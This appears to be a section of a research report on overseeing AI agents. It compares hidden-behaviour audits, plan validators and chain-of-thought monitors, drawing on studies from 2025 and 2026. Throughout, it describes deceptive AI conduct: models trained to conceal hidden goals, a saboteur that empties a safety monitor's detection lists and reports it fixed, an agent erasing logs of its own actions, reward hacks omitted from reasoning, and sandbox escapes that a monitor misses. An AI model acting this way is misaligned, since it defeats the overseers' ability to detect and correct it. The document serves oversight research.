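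Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*, with an LLM as the auditor. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which another LLM wrote many varied openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. But most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool barely helped with models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing. A newer auditor would probably do better, though newer models may also be better at hiding their behaviour.

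Audits are more reliable when the model doesn't hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an automated one had two hours to sort five models into saboteurs and harmless ones, and classified all five correctly. The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the sabotage in its summaries of single conversations, but lost this evidence when it averaged over about 2,100 of them. An overseer looking for an insincere agent should therefore read the most suspicious runs individually.

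### Separating two goals that share a plan

Goal recognition can't tell two goals apart when they lead to the same plan. The disk agent that wants the logs gone because of what they record is an example. Its real goal is 20 GB free with no copy of the logs left, and it deletes the logs and then the builds. Under both this goal and the declared one, the shortest plan takes two steps, whichever deletion comes first. The observed order therefore adds no steps under either goal, so both likelihoods are 0.5 and the probabilities of the goals don't change, however many times the agent does this on the same disk.

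Changing the disk would show which goal the agent is pursuing. Researchers in goal recognition design alter an environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines the worst-case distinctiveness of two goals as the length of the longest opening sequence that their plans share. On the full disk, it is 2, which is the length of the whole plan. On a test disk with 2 GB of logs and 25 GB of builds, deleting the builds is enough to free 20 GB, so only an agent with the hidden goal needs to delete the logs as well, and the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 1. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the measure to agents that don't plan optimally.

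The agent would delete the logs on the test disk with probability 0.27 under the declared goal and 1 under the hidden one. If it deletes them, the hidden goal's probability rises from a prior of 5% to 16%, and three independent tests with the same result would raise it to 73%. But an agent might also delete logs because they look like clutter. A better experiment would use two disks that differ only in whether the logs record the agent's own actions. If the agent deletes its own records more often than other people's, clutter can't explain the difference.

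*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a similar test that changes a model's beliefs. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts just like one that pursues the developers' intentions. To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

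| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. These were experimental versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product. Most users couldn't run this test, because it requires training the model further. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one of their examples. A disk agent might likewise notice that a test disk was artificial and leave the logs alone.

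### How far a binding plan limits the harm

One response to these worries is to have software restrict the agent to a checked plan. An insincere agent can then do only what the plan permits, whether or not anyone has discovered its real goal. This works well against a goal that requires an action outside the plan. An agent that believed the false note about privacy law still couldn't delete the exports, because the plan doesn't include that step and the rule about customer data forbids it.

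The reply is weaker when the approved plan also serves the hidden goal. The agent that wants its records destroyed needs only the approved deletions. The harm is limited to effects the reviewer accepted, but the reviewer accepted them believing that nobody needed the logs. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' audit did something similar. When a user asked it to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, it emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns and reported that the service was fixed. This could have met a goal that required only that the service be running. A reviewer would have had a chance to object if the plan had listed the step as "remove all detection patterns", but not if it had said "fix the memory error".

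Having a solver make the plan gives the agent fewer opportunities to pursue a goal other than the declared one. Of the 13 combinations of folders that satisfy both the goal and the rule about customer data, five leave no copy of the logs. An LLM that plans for itself can choose any of these five in order to delete the logs. A solver can't choose a plan for that reason, although its best plan for this disk deletes the logs anyway.

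A more dependable protection is to identify what an insincere agent would gain from tampering with and put it off limits in every task. Obvious candidates are the records of the agent's own actions, the programs that monitor it and its permissions. If a rule protected the logs as well as customer data, no valid plan could serve the hidden goal, and the task would cost 3 more. The rule would also stop an agent from erasing its records through a year of weekly clean-ups that each looked harmless.

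Restricting the changes an agent can make doesn't stop it from pursuing a goal it can achieve by reading. If the software lets the agent read files freely and checks only the calls that change something, the agent can obtain every customer's address while following the approved plan. To guard against this, an overseer has to restrict access to the exports or block the agent from sending data elsewhere.

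## Comparing declared goals with the agent's free-form reasoning

A plan check can't expose a hidden goal that the approved plan also serves, such as the disk agent's wish to destroy the records of its own actions. But if the agent mentions that wish in its chain of thought, an overseer could learn of it before the agent deletes them. Overseers therefore have a reason to read an agent's reasoning as well as its declared goal.

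### What the reasoning can reveal

An overseer can read a chain of thought without first building an action model. This matters most for open-ended requests such as "remove whatever we no longer need", which are hard to express as a goal condition. The agent might explain why it considers each folder unneeded, and the overseer could disagree. The agent might also mention something nobody thought to put in the problem file, such as a notice asking staff to keep a folder.

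*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes an agent's free-form reasoning as a unique opportunity for AI safety, because a monitor, usually another LLM, can check it for an intention to misbehave. It also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may not last.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) reports that agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning and in logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning. Access helped when an agent mentioned a side task in its reasoning but left no sign of it in its tool calls.

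### Gains over watching actions alone

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from the available evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three types:

- **Intervention:** researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor has to detect that this changed the model's behaviour.
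- **Process:** a problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** researchers measure a property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases cleared).

A monitor that flags 80% of the runs with cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears no honest runs.

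In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Extra reasoning time helped monitors more when they could read the agent's reasoning. But results varied by task, and models were very hard to monitor in one test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user.

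A preliminary result from OpenAI suggests that declared goals may tell an overseer less than free-form reasoning does. After a task, researchers asked the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the new reasoning than when they saw only the new answers. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their answers but revealed more in their reasoning. A declared goal is like one of those answers, because the agent writes it for an overseer.

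In sabotage tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do this. An overseer who saw only Mythos Preview's outputs would have missed the discrepancy.

### Influences missing from the text

Something can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. An agent clearing disk space might choose to delete the exports folder because of an instruction it found in a file, but write only that this folder was the largest.

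Training can make such omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning, and looked for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks out of its reasoning at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's reasoning included its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

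If a developer trains an agent to avoid suspicious reasoning, evidence of misbehaviour may disappear from its reasoning while the misbehaviour continues. An agent trained to write plans that pass a validator may instead learn to exploit gaps in the action model. But it can't avoid the check by leaving a deletion out of its plan, provided that the software blocks every deletion that isn't in the plan.

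### Text that need not mean what it seems to

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of reasoning. They prefer to call it "intermediate tokens". Training usually rewards only a correct final answer, so nothing ensures that this text is correct or that it explains the answer. It may resemble human reasoning because the model learned from human writing.

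Their best evidence comes from small models trained on mazes that a standard search algorithm, A*, had solved. Each training example contained the maze, a record of the search and the path. A program could check whether the search records the models wrote were valid, which is rarely possible for reasoning in English. Whether a record was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

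The researchers also trained models on search records from other mazes. These models found correct paths about as often as models trained on the right records, and sometimes more often. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed right and wrong records. Anyone who read one of these irrelevant records to find the steps that led to the path would have been misled, because the steps described a different maze.

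*Beyond Semantics* (2025), which Kambhampati co-wrote, concludes that relying on a model's free-form reasoning for monitoring in safety-critical domains is unwise until there is better evidence connecting that reasoning to the model's internal computations.

The maze results don't show how often a frontier model's reasoning is misleading, because the models were small and imitated a fixed format. A monitor can also use reasoning text that isn't a true explanation, as long as it helps predict what the agent will do, and OpenAI's evaluations suggest that it often does. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that people may sometimes be able to interpret the text, but they consider this accidental and think further training could end it. Their objection is therefore strongest when an auditor wants to know why an agent did something. For example, an agent that wrote that it chose the logs because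 they were old may have chosen them for another reason.

People can also trust the agent's reasoning too much. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants couldn't verify the answers themselves. Those who saw the reasoning, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw only the answer.

Raw reasoning is also tiring to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate four kinds of text that accompanied answers to questions about a passage. Each person rated five examples of one kind on a scale from 1 to 5.

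| Text | "I understood the reasoning" | "No major gaps" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.46 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 4.55 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.27 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Steps generated by a program | 4.56 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

Participants rated the program's steps highest, which is encouraging for approval requests that a program fills in from a template. However, they didn't have to find errors. In the study of six formats, people located errors far more reliably in a plain chain of thought than in a solution that began with a plan.

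### Monitorability in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it. But later that year, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by The Stack, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

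AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

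- **Unwritten reasoning:** without writing out its work, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous maximum was about six minutes.
- **Control over the text:** when told to leave something out of their reasoning, recent models did so more successfully than older ones, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
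- **Watching actions:** researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

The last figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

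*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and reached a similar estimate for unwritten reasoning, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that predict text better after pretraining, the first stage of training, are also better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor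 through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told a model to evade or limit monitoring, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions and shows no sign of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

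Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. The method needs no monitor during training, so it doesn't directly teach a model to satisfy one. We don't yet know whether it works at the scale of a frontier model.

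A validator checks the plan in the same way whether or not the LLM wrote out its reasoning. Software that enforces the plan blocks every change outside it, so it doesn't have to recognise suspicious actions. AISI's sandbox result is still relevant to declared goals, because an agent that escaped its sandbox might get around that software too.

### The two records on four tests

The four tests for a declared goal also apply to a chain of thought. The middle column below applies when a validator checks a plan against the goal and the stated limits.

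| Test | Declared goal and checked plan | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| States everything wanted and forbidden? | only what somebody wrote down | may add facts nobody wrote down, but may omit important ones |
| Can a machine check it? | yes, if the action model is accurate | only through another model's judgment |
| Binds the agent? | yes, if software enforces the plan | no |
| True of what drives the agent? | yes for a solver, unknown for an LLM | often informative, but not guaranteed |

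Neither record is complete, but omissions are easier to interpret in the formal one. A validator can still list what the plan does to the logs when the goal and the limits don't mention them. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the logs, the overseer can't tell whether the agent ignored them, considered them without writing anything, or left them out on purpose.

A formal record is clearly easier for a machine to check than free-form reasoning. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) splits the work of auditing an agent's inputs and outputs between an LLM and a program. The LLM labels events, such as the arrival of an invoice, and the program checks their order against a rule in temporal logic. Suppose the rule is that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice. When a valid invoice arrives, the program adds "pay this invoice" to what the agent still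 has to do and keeps it there until the agent pays, however many steps that takes.

With this division of labour, even small labelling models matched or beat frontier LLMs that judged the whole record by themselves. The LLMs' accuracy fell as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. An LLM monitor is likely to have similar difficulties with an agent's reasoning over a long task.

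An overseer also can't hold an agent to its chain of thought, because no program can reliably determine whether an action matches a paragraph of English. A monitor can still stop an agent whose reasoning looks dangerous, but it may not see all the reasoning before the agent starts acting. An overseer sees a complete plan before the first action, whereas an agent in a loop may carry out one deletion before writing its reasoning for the next. Overseers may also lack access to the reasoning, and not only with OpenAI's Codex. Kambhampati and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic don't show users the actual intermediate text either.

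The case for relying on the chain of thought is strongest on the fourth test. OpenAI's follow-up questions suggest that an LLM's statements to an overseer reveal less than its reasoning does. So if nothing enforces the plan, the reasoning probably predicts the agent's actions better than the plan does.

### A deletion that the validator catches

Suppose the disk clean-up has grown to 40 steps, and the domain includes an action that empties the archive. The agent plans to archive the exports early and empty the archive near the end, and its reasoning about each step is honest.

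| Step | What the agent writes | Exports on the disk? | Exports in the archive? | Rule about customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Archiving the largest folder frees 30 GB and loses nothing. | no | yes | holds |
| 3–37 | Notes on other folders | no | yes | holds |
| 38 | The archive is full of old files, so I can empty it. | no | no | broken |

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning has to connect step 38 with a remark from 36 steps earlier to catch the problem. A strong monitor might well do this, but it could also accept both sentences because each sounds sensible on its own. The validator will find the broken rule however long the plan is. If the agent has to submit the whole plan first, the validator rejects it before the agent removes the exports from the disk.

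The fault here is that a monitor can't use the reasoning to detect the dangerous behaviour, not that the reasoning is unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that even readable and faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can do this.

### A deletion that only the reasoning reveals

Suppose the agent is planning the original clean-up, with the rule about customer data in force. While looking through the logs folder, it finds a notice asking staff to keep the logs for a court case. It writes that it will go ahead because the notice isn't among the rules it received, and submits the plan to delete the logs and the builds.

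The validator approves this plan because nobody has defined a predicate for court cases. The list of changes shows that the logs will disappear but not why that matters. A monitor that reads the reasoning could pause the agent and show the notice to a person.

That person could then add a rule to protect the logs. They would have learned the missing fact from the agent's reasoning, and the rule would apply to later plans even if the agent never mentioned the notice again.

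This comparison works because the agent has nothing to hide. An agent with a hidden motive might not write about it, and then neither its declared goals nor its reasoning would reveal it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Deleting the logs under an approved plan is such a case, because the actions look entirely normal.

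### An experiment that could compare them

No published experiment appears to have directly compared declared goals with free-form reasoning in the same agents. Alamdari and colleagues come close, but they apply both their formal checks and their LLM judges to inputs and outputs rather than chains of thought. OpenAI's evaluations compare reasoning with actions, but the agents don't declare a formal goal or submit a plan for validation.

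A direct comparison could give the same runs to monitors with different evidence:

1. the actions alone
2. the actions, the declared goal and the validator's report on the plan
3. the actions and the chain of thought
4. all of these

The tasks should include harmless runs and several kinds of failure: a misread goal, a missing limit, an action outside the plan, and a hidden side task that the approved plan also serves. The researchers would need to know the right verdict for each run. They should report each kind of failure separately, because an average would depend on how many of each kind they included.

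During this comparison, the software should record departures from the plan without blocking them, because blocking would prevent some of the failures that the monitors are supposed to detect. A separate test could measure how much harm blocking prevents and how many useful tasks it stops.

The most useful result would be how far the two records overlap. If V is the set of harmful runs that the plan check catches and C is the set that the reasoning monitor catches, the share that at least one of them catches is

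P(V ∪ C) = P(V) + P(C) − P(V ∩ C).

Suppose a check on declared goals and a check on free-form reasoning each catch 70% of harmful runs. If they catch the same runs, using both still catches only 70%. If their misses are independent, using both catches 91%, and if they never miss the same run, using both catches all of them. If each also wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs, using both would wrongly flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

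Combining the two methods would raise g-mean² from 0.67 to 0.82 if both their misses and their false alarms were independent. But that is unlikely, because an agent that hides a side task from its reasoning may also choose a side task that fits an approved plan.

The experiment should also include agents that don't have to declare a goal. Declaring one might change what an agent writes in its chain of thought, for example by leading it to repeat the declared goal instead of mentioning its doubts. Comparing the two groups would show whether requiring a declared goal makes the chain of thought less informative.
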